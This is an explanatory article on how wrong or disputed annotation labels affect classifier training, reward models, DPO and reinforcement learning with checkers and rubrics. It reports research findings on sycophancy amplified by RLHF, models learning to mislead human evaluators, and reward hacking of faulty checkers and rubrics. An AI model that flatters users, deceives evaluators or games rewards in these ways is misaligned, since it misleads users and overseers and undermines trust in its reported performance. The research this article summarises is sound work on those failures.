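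Take a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a comment is spam, in which chance flips a share r of the labels, with r below one half. A developer trains several classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories, and keeps the one that disagrees with the labels least often. If a classifier's true error rate is e, it can disagree with a label because it is wrong and the label is right, which happens on e × (1 − r) of the items. It can also disagree because it is right and the label is wrong, which happens on (1 − e) × r of them. In total:

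observed disagreement = r + (1 − 2r) × e

When fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, ranking classifiers by how often they disagree with the labels gives the same order as ranking them by their true error rates. But the differences between them are multiplied by 1 − 2r, where r is the fraction of labels flipped. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) traces this result to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. For example, if 20% of labels are flipped, classifiers that are wrong on 5% and 15% of items disagree with the labels on 23% and 29%, so the better one leads by 6 points instead of 10.

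A smaller lead takes more data to detect. Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of items, so the data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2r)².

| Labels flipped at random | Signal left | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
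| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

At 50%, the labels contain no information and no amount of data will help.

Wrong labels increase the number of labels needed to train a model, even when several people label each item and the majority decides. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares this method with collecting one label for each of a larger number of items. With either method, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2r)², where r is the probability that a label is wrong, and majority voting needs slightly more. The comparison counts only labels, so repeated labels may still be the better choice when items are scarce, as with scans of a rare disease.

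Real annotators make more mistakes on hard items than on easy ones. As long as each item is more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly, a perfect classifier still disagrees with the labels least, but the ranking of imperfect classifiers can be reversed. Suppose nobody mislabels the easy items but 40% of the labels on hard items are wrong. A classifier that fails on 10% of all items, all of them easy, will look worse than one that fails on 15%, all of them hard, because the noisy labels hide most of the second classifier's mistakes.

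If most labels for some kind of item are wrong, the classifier that best fits the labels will also be wrong about those items. Even a small share of mistakes can do serious damage if they fall in the worst places. Diochnos gives a proof, originally by Kearns and Li, that no learning method can guarantee an error rate below 5% if an opponent can replace the items and labels in about 4.8% of the data. Annotators rarely try to corrupt the data, and the proof concerns the worst case. If labels were flipped at random instead, a model could still learn something at ten times that rate, given enough data.

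### What happens to a preference comparison

If 80% of careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and 25% of the labels are flipped at random, A will win 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time in the data.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)). The true gap is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39, but the noisy data give ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. The reward model still ranks A above B, but it underestimates the difference by more than half.

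The reward gap shrinks even more when the choice is clear. A 99% preference appears as 74.5%, and its gap falls from 4.60 to 1.07, so the reward model will badly underestimate how much worse a terrible answer is. Training balances the reward against a penalty for changing the language model, so a smaller gap produces a smaller improvement.

A developer who knows the flip rate, r, can undo the shrinkage: (0.65 − 0.25) / (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.80. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Because it divides by 1 − 2r, it magnifies chance variation when r is close to one half.

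Collecting more labels doesn't help if the annotators share a mistake. Suppose that one of two answers is false but 60% of annotators prefer it because it sounds better. The reward model will score the false answer higher by ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a developer might still doubt which answer people prefer. With 10,000, it is about one point, and the developer can be confident in the wrong ranking.

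Majority voting makes the false answer more likely. A single annotator picks it 60% of the time, but a majority of 11 independent annotators picks it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time.

### Experiments with random flips

Image classifiers can tolerate a great deal of random error in their training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled handwritten digit, and their classifier still got more than 90% of the test digits right. Among 101 such labels, the right digit appears about 11 times and each of the other nine about 10 times, so the right digit is still the most common label even though 89% of the labels are wrong. This tolerance required a larger dataset.

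In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved that certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy, given unlimited data, if errors are spread evenly and affect less than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of categories. The limit is 50% for two categories and 90% for ten digits, so the 2017 experiment was just inside it.

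Preference data has much less room for error. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested this on summaries and chatbot replies. They used a large reward model's rankings as the correct labels, flipped between 5% and 50% of them, and trained a smaller language model on the result with DPO. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers above the original model's.

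When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong but did harm at 50%. This roughly fits the mathematics, in which the amount of data needed rises much faster at high error rates.

Gao and colleagues also found that the type of noise made little difference. But they tested only random flips, flips that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and random errors in the scores. None of these consistently favoured one kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't show that shared mistakes are equally harmless.

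Later studies confirm that random flips make plain DPO worse. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method it tested got worse as the share of flipped labels in a set of safety comparisons rose from 0% to 30%, and that plain DPO was among the most sensitive. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the item and also found that plain DPO declined quickly, while methods designed for noisy labels declined less. Each paper reports that its own proposed method performed best, so the rankings need independent confirmation.

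Some corrections for wrong labels appear to work very well. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers flipped the labels on up to 30% of 19,852 comparisons, then trained a small language model with a method that gives doubtful labels less weight. At every flip rate, this model did better, as judged by a reward model, than one trained with plain DPO on the unflipped labels. Part of the advantage may come from a better training method, or from correcting for mistakes already in the "clean" data, rather than from undoing the flips.

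Finding the mistakes automatically is harder. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a marker that estimates during training whether each label has been flipped. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the marker scored a random flipped label higher than a random unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another sample, a separate reward model's scores conflicted with 22.9% of the supposedly clean labels. Some of those labels may be mistakes, but the reward model may also be wrong, or the answers may be too similar in quality to rank.

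### Flattery, length and confidence

Annotators can pass on a bias while giving honest answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises research on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants. They also found that people in existing preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Perez and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more sycophantic.

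Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a modest preference for agreement into a strong habit. Under idealised conditions, the chance that the trained model gives an answer is proportional to

starting probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly training pursues the reward rather than keeping the model close to its starting point. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators preferred the false answer to the true one. If the model initially gives each answer half the time, after training it gives the false answer 60% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10, even if hardly any annotators strongly preferred it.

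The effect depends partly on the starting model. With β = 5, a model that initially gives the false answer 1% of the time will give it about 7% of the time after training. Stronger training can also increase flattery even if flattering answers don't receive higher rewards on average, as long as a few of them receive extremely high scores.

Shapira and colleagues note that most earlier evidence was observational and did not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the training method. In their computational experiments, flattering answers often received higher rewards, and this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested. Because the researchers added bias to the data in some tests, the experiments are better evidence that labels can cause flattery than of how much of a commercial chatbot's flattery comes from its annotators.

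Length can have a similar effect. Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that a reward based only on length could reproduce most of preference training's improvement over the starting model. An annotator who chooses a longer answer may be right to do so because it covers more, but the reward model goes wrong if it gives credit for length itself.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in answers that sounded more assertive. Giving each annotator the time and sources to check the claims might correct this, but adding more annotators would not.

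A model can also become more persuasive without becoming more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers used an imperfect reward to train models to answer questions and write programs. The models learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers or programs were wrong. The researchers then repeated the training with a reward given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test.

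In the programming task, this made the evaluators more confident and better at judging when their confidence was justified. In the question-answering task, the explanations became less convincing and people often chose "unsure". The correct reward removed much of the incentive to mislead, but it did not reward good explanations.

This also makes it harder to judge annotators' performance. If a new model is better at making wrong answers look right, the people who check its answers will make more mistakes even if they are as careful as before, so a fixed accuracy target becomes more difficult to meet.

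### Wrong answer keys and faulty checks

For mathematics and programming tasks, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. People still write many of the answer keys and tests that these programs use, so their mistakes can make the reward wrong.

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines the rates of the two errors in one number:

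J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

If both rates equal r, J is 1 − 2r, the same factor as before. The paper predicts that random errors only slow learning when J is above zero, stop it when J is zero, and make the model worse when J is below zero. Its experiments with programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero.

In other experiments, random errors sometimes did more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the training setup.

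Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that models can learn well from entirely wrong answer keys. They re-examined a dataset that researchers had built from a model's answers that were marked wrong, and found that 16.4% of those answers were right. Some problems had several correct answers but only one in the key, and the checking software had sometimes failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

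Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test was 9% lower than after training on correct answers. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Even when 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5%. When half were wrong, five training methods, including one designed to correct for noisy rewards, failed to restore the lost accuracy.

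These wrong answers were especially harmful because they came from the model itself. It already tended to produce them, so it easily earned rewards for repeating its mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher when it trained on them than when it trained on correct answers.

The same paper also tests real human errors. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating ordinary questions into database queries. One author corrected the answers and another checked the corrections. They changed 372 answers, or 62%. Across five models, training on the original answers gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is strong evidence that annotation errors matter, because only the answers changed. But an error rate of 62% is far above that of most datasets, so correcting a dataset with 3% errors is unlikely to bring a similar gain.

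Gupta and Joshi argue that these results mostly fit together once researchers distinguish labels flipped at random from wrong answers that match the model's existing tendencies. They list four open disagreements, including why random rewards can raise test scores. In a 2025 experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. The test problems may have been in Qwen's training data, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to the training method or to the model's existing skill. Whichever explanation is right, a higher test score does not prove that the labels were good.

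### Errors that a model can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors into a checker to compare their effects. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the right answer. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Moderate random errors mainly delayed progress. A checker that rejected correct answers written in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed Qwen for longer, because it learned to answer in Chinese.

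Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy for two of these tests; with a correct checker, it was 85.6%. When the faulty checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model could write "Certainly" and still reason soundly, but to include "python" it learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number.

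The initial error rate did not predict the damage. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, either above and below it or only on one side. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

These were artificial errors in a simple task, and an annotator's mistakes may be harder for a model to exploit. Still, a developer who knows only that a checker is right 98% of the time cannot tell whether the other 2% will slow training slightly or ruin it. Gupta and Joshi also warn that the findings may not carry over to other models, because 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

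### Rubrics that reward the wrong things

Rubrics can also introduce mistakes, because a person may write a poor criterion or the AI grader that applies it may misjudge an answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as the answer's true quality plus bias plus random error. Random error tends to average out over many answers, but training can teach a model to produce whatever the bias favours, such as long or flattering answers.

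Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied both problems at Scale AI. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader, and had a panel of three leading models check the grades. With the weak grader, the share of recently credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader produced the same pattern when they trained two larger models.

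In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only one. For example, a criterion might require both a drug's dose and its main side effect, and the grader might give full credit for the dose alone. Splitting such criteria could help, though the study didn't test this.

The strong grader could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges with the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but Gupta and Joshi report that judges without a rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics had no negatively weighted criteria, so adding material could earn points but would rarely lose any. Mahmoud and colleagues think this helps explain the result, but their evidence is a correlation. All the judges were also AI models, although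 they agreed with human graders about as much as human graders agreed with one another.

A rubric writer can therefore do harm even if every criterion is correct. If ten criteria list facts to include and none penalises false or irrelevant claims, a reviewer who checks each criterion separately may approve all ten.

### Patterns that start in the instructions

A dataset can also be lopsided when every label is correct. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions and other examples written by crowdworkers. For each dataset, they identified a word pattern that recurred in the instructions' examples, then searched for it in the data the workers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and about 61% of the collected data.

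In a dataset about the duration of events, every example in the instructions used the phrase "How long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions, though there are many other ways to ask about duration. In another dataset, about 36% of the instruction examples asked for the name of a person or thing, but almost 60% of the workers' questions did. When the researchers collected new data for two of the tasks without showing workers any examples, the patterns became much less common.

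Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed these patterns, then tested them on questions that did and didn't. On questions without the patterns, smaller models scored 24.5% lower on average and larger ones 8.3% lower. With the full training data, the gaps fell to about 7% and 3%. On a numerical reasoning test, the score on questions without the pattern rose from 31.8 to 78.9 once the training data included other kinds of questions.

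The study is several years old, covers mostly question-answering, and used models far smaller than today's. Its larger models were affected less, so the effect may be weaker now. But the finding still matters for accuracy targets, because a reviewer could mark every one of these questions correct. An annotator who copied the examples closely would probably seem more reliable than one who invented a different kind of question, even though the second would have added more to the dataset.

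### Which errors are worth paying to remove?

The effect of random errors depends mainly on how common they are. Reducing them from 5% to 2% cuts the amount of data needed by about 12%, so if items are plentiful, a client should pay at most about 14% more per label. Reducing them from 30% to 20%, a range more relevant to preference comparisons, cuts the data needed by more than half. A client could then pay over twice as much per label and still save money.

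This calculation does not apply to gold labels or test questions, because a mistake in one distorts the score of every annotator or model tested on it. It also does not apply when a project can't get more items. In those cases, a second expert's time may be well spent even when the error rate is low.

Correcting a systematic error usually helps more than correcting another kind of error, especially if a model can earn rewards by reproducing it. Wrongly accepted answers (false positives) deserve attention first. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment in which J was 0.3 and a model trained with correct rewards scored 20.8. The score fell to 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and to 14.6 when most were false positives. False negatives, or wrongly rejected answers, are still worth fixing where doing so takes little effort. In another study, correcting them raised a model's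 score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Systematic errors are usually best corrected at their source. In the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, re-verifying the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys. In one project, repairing the 18 worst sets of software tests removed about half of the expected false positives. In another, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

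Repairing rubrics may offer similar savings. One method, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), hides some criteria at random during training so that a model can't keep exploiting the same ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the faulty criteria in place, and proposes repairing them before training starts. The two approaches can be combined, but a developer who repairs a bad criterion once won't have to compensate for it in every later training run.

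## Is disagreement between annotators an error?

Whether disagreement is an error depends on what the client wants. If every annotator is supposed to apply the same rule, two different labels mean that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. If the client wants to know what people think, both labels may be right, and a target that penalises one of them makes the data worse. Researchers disagree about how much annotation work is of each kind.

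### The case for a single correct label

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues for consistent labels in his letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*. He imagines annotators checking pictures of phones for scratches. They all ignore scratches smaller than 1 mm and mark those larger than 3 mm, but they are inconsistent about those in between. If they agree to mark every scratch above 1.5 mm, the labels become less noisy and a model learns better from them.

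Suppose 30% of the phones have a scratch between 1 and 3 mm, and annotators each have their own cut-off somewhere in that range. If scratches and cut-offs are both spread evenly, a scratch in that range falls between two annotators' cut-offs a third of the time. The two will disagree on 10% of all phones, however carefully they look. An annotator scored against her colleague's labels would be 90% accurate. With a shared cut-off, she could get close to 100% without working harder.

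Ng treats a low human score as a reason to redefine the labels, so his argument does not support firms that reject annotators when they disagree.

The example works because the 1.5 mm cut-off is a business decision about which phones to sell, and the manufacturer is entitled to make it. If customers return phones with 1.2 mm scratches, the labels will be consistent but wrong for their purpose. For other questions, such as whether a joke is funny, nobody has the authority to choose a cut-off for everyone else.

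### The case for keeping the disagreement

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that some questions have one right answer, such as whether an image contains a bird. She doubts that there is one right answer to whether a comment is toxic, or to what people mean when they answer "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent". She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be valid, and she keeps "error" for things like lapses of attention. She cites research that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and Aroyo and Welty's 2015 argument that an item can have a range of reasonable interpretations.

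Many projects take the majority label or throw out items with low agreement. Plank points out that throwing out these items wastes data and can make the trained model worse. She would rather have teams publish all the annotators' labels so that others can decide how to use them.

Munir and colleagues criticise the "noisy sensor" fallacy, which treats annotators like thermometers in one room. Averaging the thermometers' readings removes some of the error because they all measure the same temperature. Common statistical methods make the same assumption about annotators and give less weight to those who often differ from the rest. But the review describes research on street safety in poorer countries, where men's perceptions missed risks that women experienced. If eight men and two women rate a street, the majority label may record only the men's view, and a method that judges reliability by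 agreement will rate the women as poor annotators.

The thermometer comparison suits counting the people in a photograph of a street, but not judging how safe the street feels. Munir and colleagues present their criticism of the comparison as general, although it is much stronger for judgments of safety than for counts.

### Asking for a view or applying a policy

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that a team should choose between two kinds of annotation before the work begins. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, which suits a researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one set of guidelines, which suits a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy. A team that doesn't choose gets data that neither record a range of beliefs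 nor reflect one belief consistently.

One experiment randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every group judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful, but with different instructions. It measured agreement using a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
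| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not raise agreement. Annotators who had it labeled posts much like those who gave their personal views, and disagreed about the same ones. Evidently, telling annotators that a standard exists is not enough if they can't see how it applies to the item they are labeling.

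Agreement limits accuracy. Given these figures, average accuracy against any fixed set of answers could have been at most 97% with the detailed guidelines and 86% with the short definition. A client who supplied only the definition and demanded 95% would have set a target the group could not meet, though the same target might have been fair for people with the full guidelines.

When annotators are asked to apply a policy, Röttger and colleagues call disagreement "a call to action", because either an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. A strict standard is useful for such tasks if somebody checks which of these happened. When annotators are instead asked what they personally feel, a gold label can only record what somebody else felt.

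Neither approach is easy to carry out. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021, and even guidelines that long leave gaps. Somebody also has to decide whose beliefs the guidelines will follow. A project that collects opinions may need dozens or hundreds of suitable people per item to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that asked 641 people about only 15 texts. Three votes are far too few. If the public is split 60–40, a majority of three randomly chosen people will favour the less popular view 35% of the time.

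### Describing an item and judging it

Even with a clear rule, annotators' answers depend on which question they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, so the one for dogs excluded any that were large, badly groomed or aggressive.

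One group of Mechanical Turk workers said whether each of three features was present in an item, without knowing the rule. Marking any of the three counted as a violation. A second group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group labelled every item.

People who only described the features produced more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was greatest on contentious items. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on up to 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. Telling the people who described features about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office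 or school, did not remove the gap.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. Calling a dog aggressive on a form has no obvious consequences, whereas ruling that it breaks the building's policy could leave its owner without a home. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Models trained on labels that described features also found too many violations and were less accurate at predicting how people would apply the rule. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the data.

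This could happen without anyone in either group being careless. If a firm used the first group's answers as gold labels for the second, it would mark down many people who had applied the rule sensibly. Adding annotators would not help with a shared bias like this.

Replacing a judgement with a checklist to improve consistency may raise agreement but still give harsher verdicts than people would. According to Balagopalan and colleagues, even detailed guidelines of the kind Röttger and colleagues tested don't avoid this problem, because annotators still say whether a post is hateful, not whether it breaks the platform's policy.

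Collecting direct judgements is more expensive. Hadfield, one of the study's authors, says in *Can AI be better trained?* that developers have to be careful about how they ask for such labels and whom they ask. *Study*, Zewe's report for MIT News, mentions a possible compromise in which a model is trained on descriptions and then adjusted with a small number of direct judgements. The researchers had not yet tried this.

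### If 60% prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B

Preference comparisons often ask for a view, and merging them can hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Sixty find A slightly more useful and would rate it 1 point higher on a ten-point scale. The other 40 find B much more useful and would rate it 5 points higher. A wins the vote, but B is more useful on average:

(40 × 5 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 1.4 points

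What a model can learn depends on what the developer keeps.

| Information kept | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Majority label | A is better |
| All 100 votes | 60% choose A |
| Votes and strength of preference | B is 1.4 points more useful on average |
| Votes, strength and who voted | A suits one group and B suits the other |

When the Bradley-Terry model described earlier is trained on only the majority label, it treats A as the certain winner, so the gap between the scores keeps widening until something else stops it. If it is trained on all the votes instead, the gap settles at 0.41, as in the earlier 60–40 example. That gap reflects the split, but A still scores higher, and the data don't show that B's supporters care more.

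*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more concrete example, in which a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

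The answer that is most useful on average shouldn't necessarily always win. Giving more weight to strong preferences favours people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous, and it also tempts annotators to exaggerate. Someone has to choose how to combine the votes, and a developer who uses the standard method has made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose the developer adds a third answer, C. The 60 people rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

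| Answer | Comparisons with the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% prefer it to B, 60% to C | 60% |
| B | 40% prefer it to A, 100% to C | 70% |
| C | 40% prefer it to A, 0% to B | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, although a majority still prefers A to each of the other answers. Nobody changed their mind about A and B; the developer only added an answer that almost nobody wanted. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on learning from votes, describes this as a known failure of the Borda count.

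Averaging does little harm if differences between people affect every answer in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking then matches average usefulness. Averaging causes problems when an answer matters far more to some people than to others.

People with a weak preference will sometimes choose differently when asked again. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that developers can use this inconsistency to infer how strong a preference is if many comparisons come from one person, or from people with identical preferences. But a dataset may contain only one comparison from each unnamed person, and then a weak preference that everyone shares can look the same as a firm disagreement between two groups.

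Merging labels also causes trouble when annotators followed different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

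The researchers then trained a reward model that records disagreement by giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. When they judged answers cautiously, by the low end of the range, the rate of harmful choices fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they used the average score instead, the rate of harmful choices was 32.1%, higher than with the ordinary model.

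### How often preferences really differ

Annotators often disagree about which chatbot answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* reports that annotators favoured different answers in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which they had only slight preferences. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one model replied with 356 words and the other with 53.

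The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and vague requests to about a fifth in each dataset. They concluded that factors like these influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most reflected people's tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the texts, so they could identify reasons careful annotators might disagree but not whether the annotators had been careful. They also agreed with each other only moderately about the causes (kappa about 0.6).

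Ordinary reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if researchers trained the models on every vote. Models that gave each answer a range of scores were better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

A range of scores is also more informative than an average when annotators split into groups with different opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated ratings often form clusters or opposite extremes instead of scattering around an average. If half the annotators give an answer 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, the average is 3, which nobody chose.

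### Training on the spread of votes

For tasks with a fixed list of labels, a developer can train on "soft labels", which record the share of annotators who chose each one. Suppose 60% call a comment hateful and a model gives a probability of *q* that it is. The training penalty is then

−0.6 × ln(*q*) − 0.4 × ln(1 − *q*)

Suppose 60% of annotators choose one label and 40% choose another. If a developer trains a model on all of their labels using log loss, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the majority label a probability of 60%. The penalty is 0.67 at that probability and 1.85 at 99%. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the penalties are 0.51 and 0.01, so training rewards the model for being almost certain about a question that divides people.

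*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on three sets of ambiguous items. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but made no significant difference to accuracy on a politeness task or a set of photographs. On all three sets, soft labels also brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' split. The paper gives the average reduction in this gap as 32%, but its detailed results show reductions of about 32%, 13% and 16%, which average about 20%.

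Collecting new votes could help partly by correcting old mistakes. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated this effect from the benefit of soft labels, which record how annotators' votes were split, by relabelling images and training models on either the new majority labels or the new soft labels. On a set of ambiguous images, soft labels added another 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy.

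Developers don't need a special training method to keep this information. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained an image classifier on one annotator's vote at a time, switching to another vote on each pass through the data. This worked as well as soft labels, and both fitted people's judgements much better than majority labels did. When they gave images the votes from other images, accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance. The benefit therefore came from information about which images divided people, not just from making the model less certain in general.

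Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, found that much of the benefit is available without retraining. They studied 9,553 bullying comments on Instagram, each rated for severity by five Mechanical Turk workers. All five agreed on only 4.1% of them. They trained a model on the majority labels and then adjusted its predicted probabilities. The table shows how much closer each step brought the model to its best achievable fit.

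| Method | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Make the model less confident, using only majority labels | 50% |
| Adjust it more finely, still using only majority labels | 58% |
| Adjust it to fit the annotators' votes | 67% |
| Train it on the votes as well | 70% |

Half of the possible improvement came from correcting the model's overconfidence, which required no information about who disagreed. On two other datasets, about irony and abusive messages, adjusting the model to the annotators' votes gave no further improvement. A developer with a limited budget might therefore start by correcting the model's confidence and collect extra votes only if that isn't enough.

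In the same study, annotators scored poorly when the majority was the standard. Bisharat and colleagues compared each person's labels with the majority of the other four, using a score that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Annotators averaged 0.53, while the best models scored about 0.68 to 0.70. The comparison is not exact, because the models were scored against the majority of all five votes. But a manager who used this measure would probably rate a model above the people who supplied its training data.

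Keeping the spread of votes doesn't make a model fair to every group. On the irony dataset, which recorded annotators' gender, keeping the spread improved the model's match with both men's and women's judgements but did not narrow the gap between them. A single model predicts one split of votes for each comment, so it can't reflect any difference in how men and women read that comment.

Evidence on chatbots is more limited. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts. Training on every rating reduced the toxicity of the models' answers by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes. But majority voting merged 5,475 toxicity ratings into at most 1,761 labels, so part of the difference may come from having more training data. Each answer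 also had only about three raters. Their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, but that includes people who chose neighbouring points on a five-point scale.

### Separating carelessness from a different view

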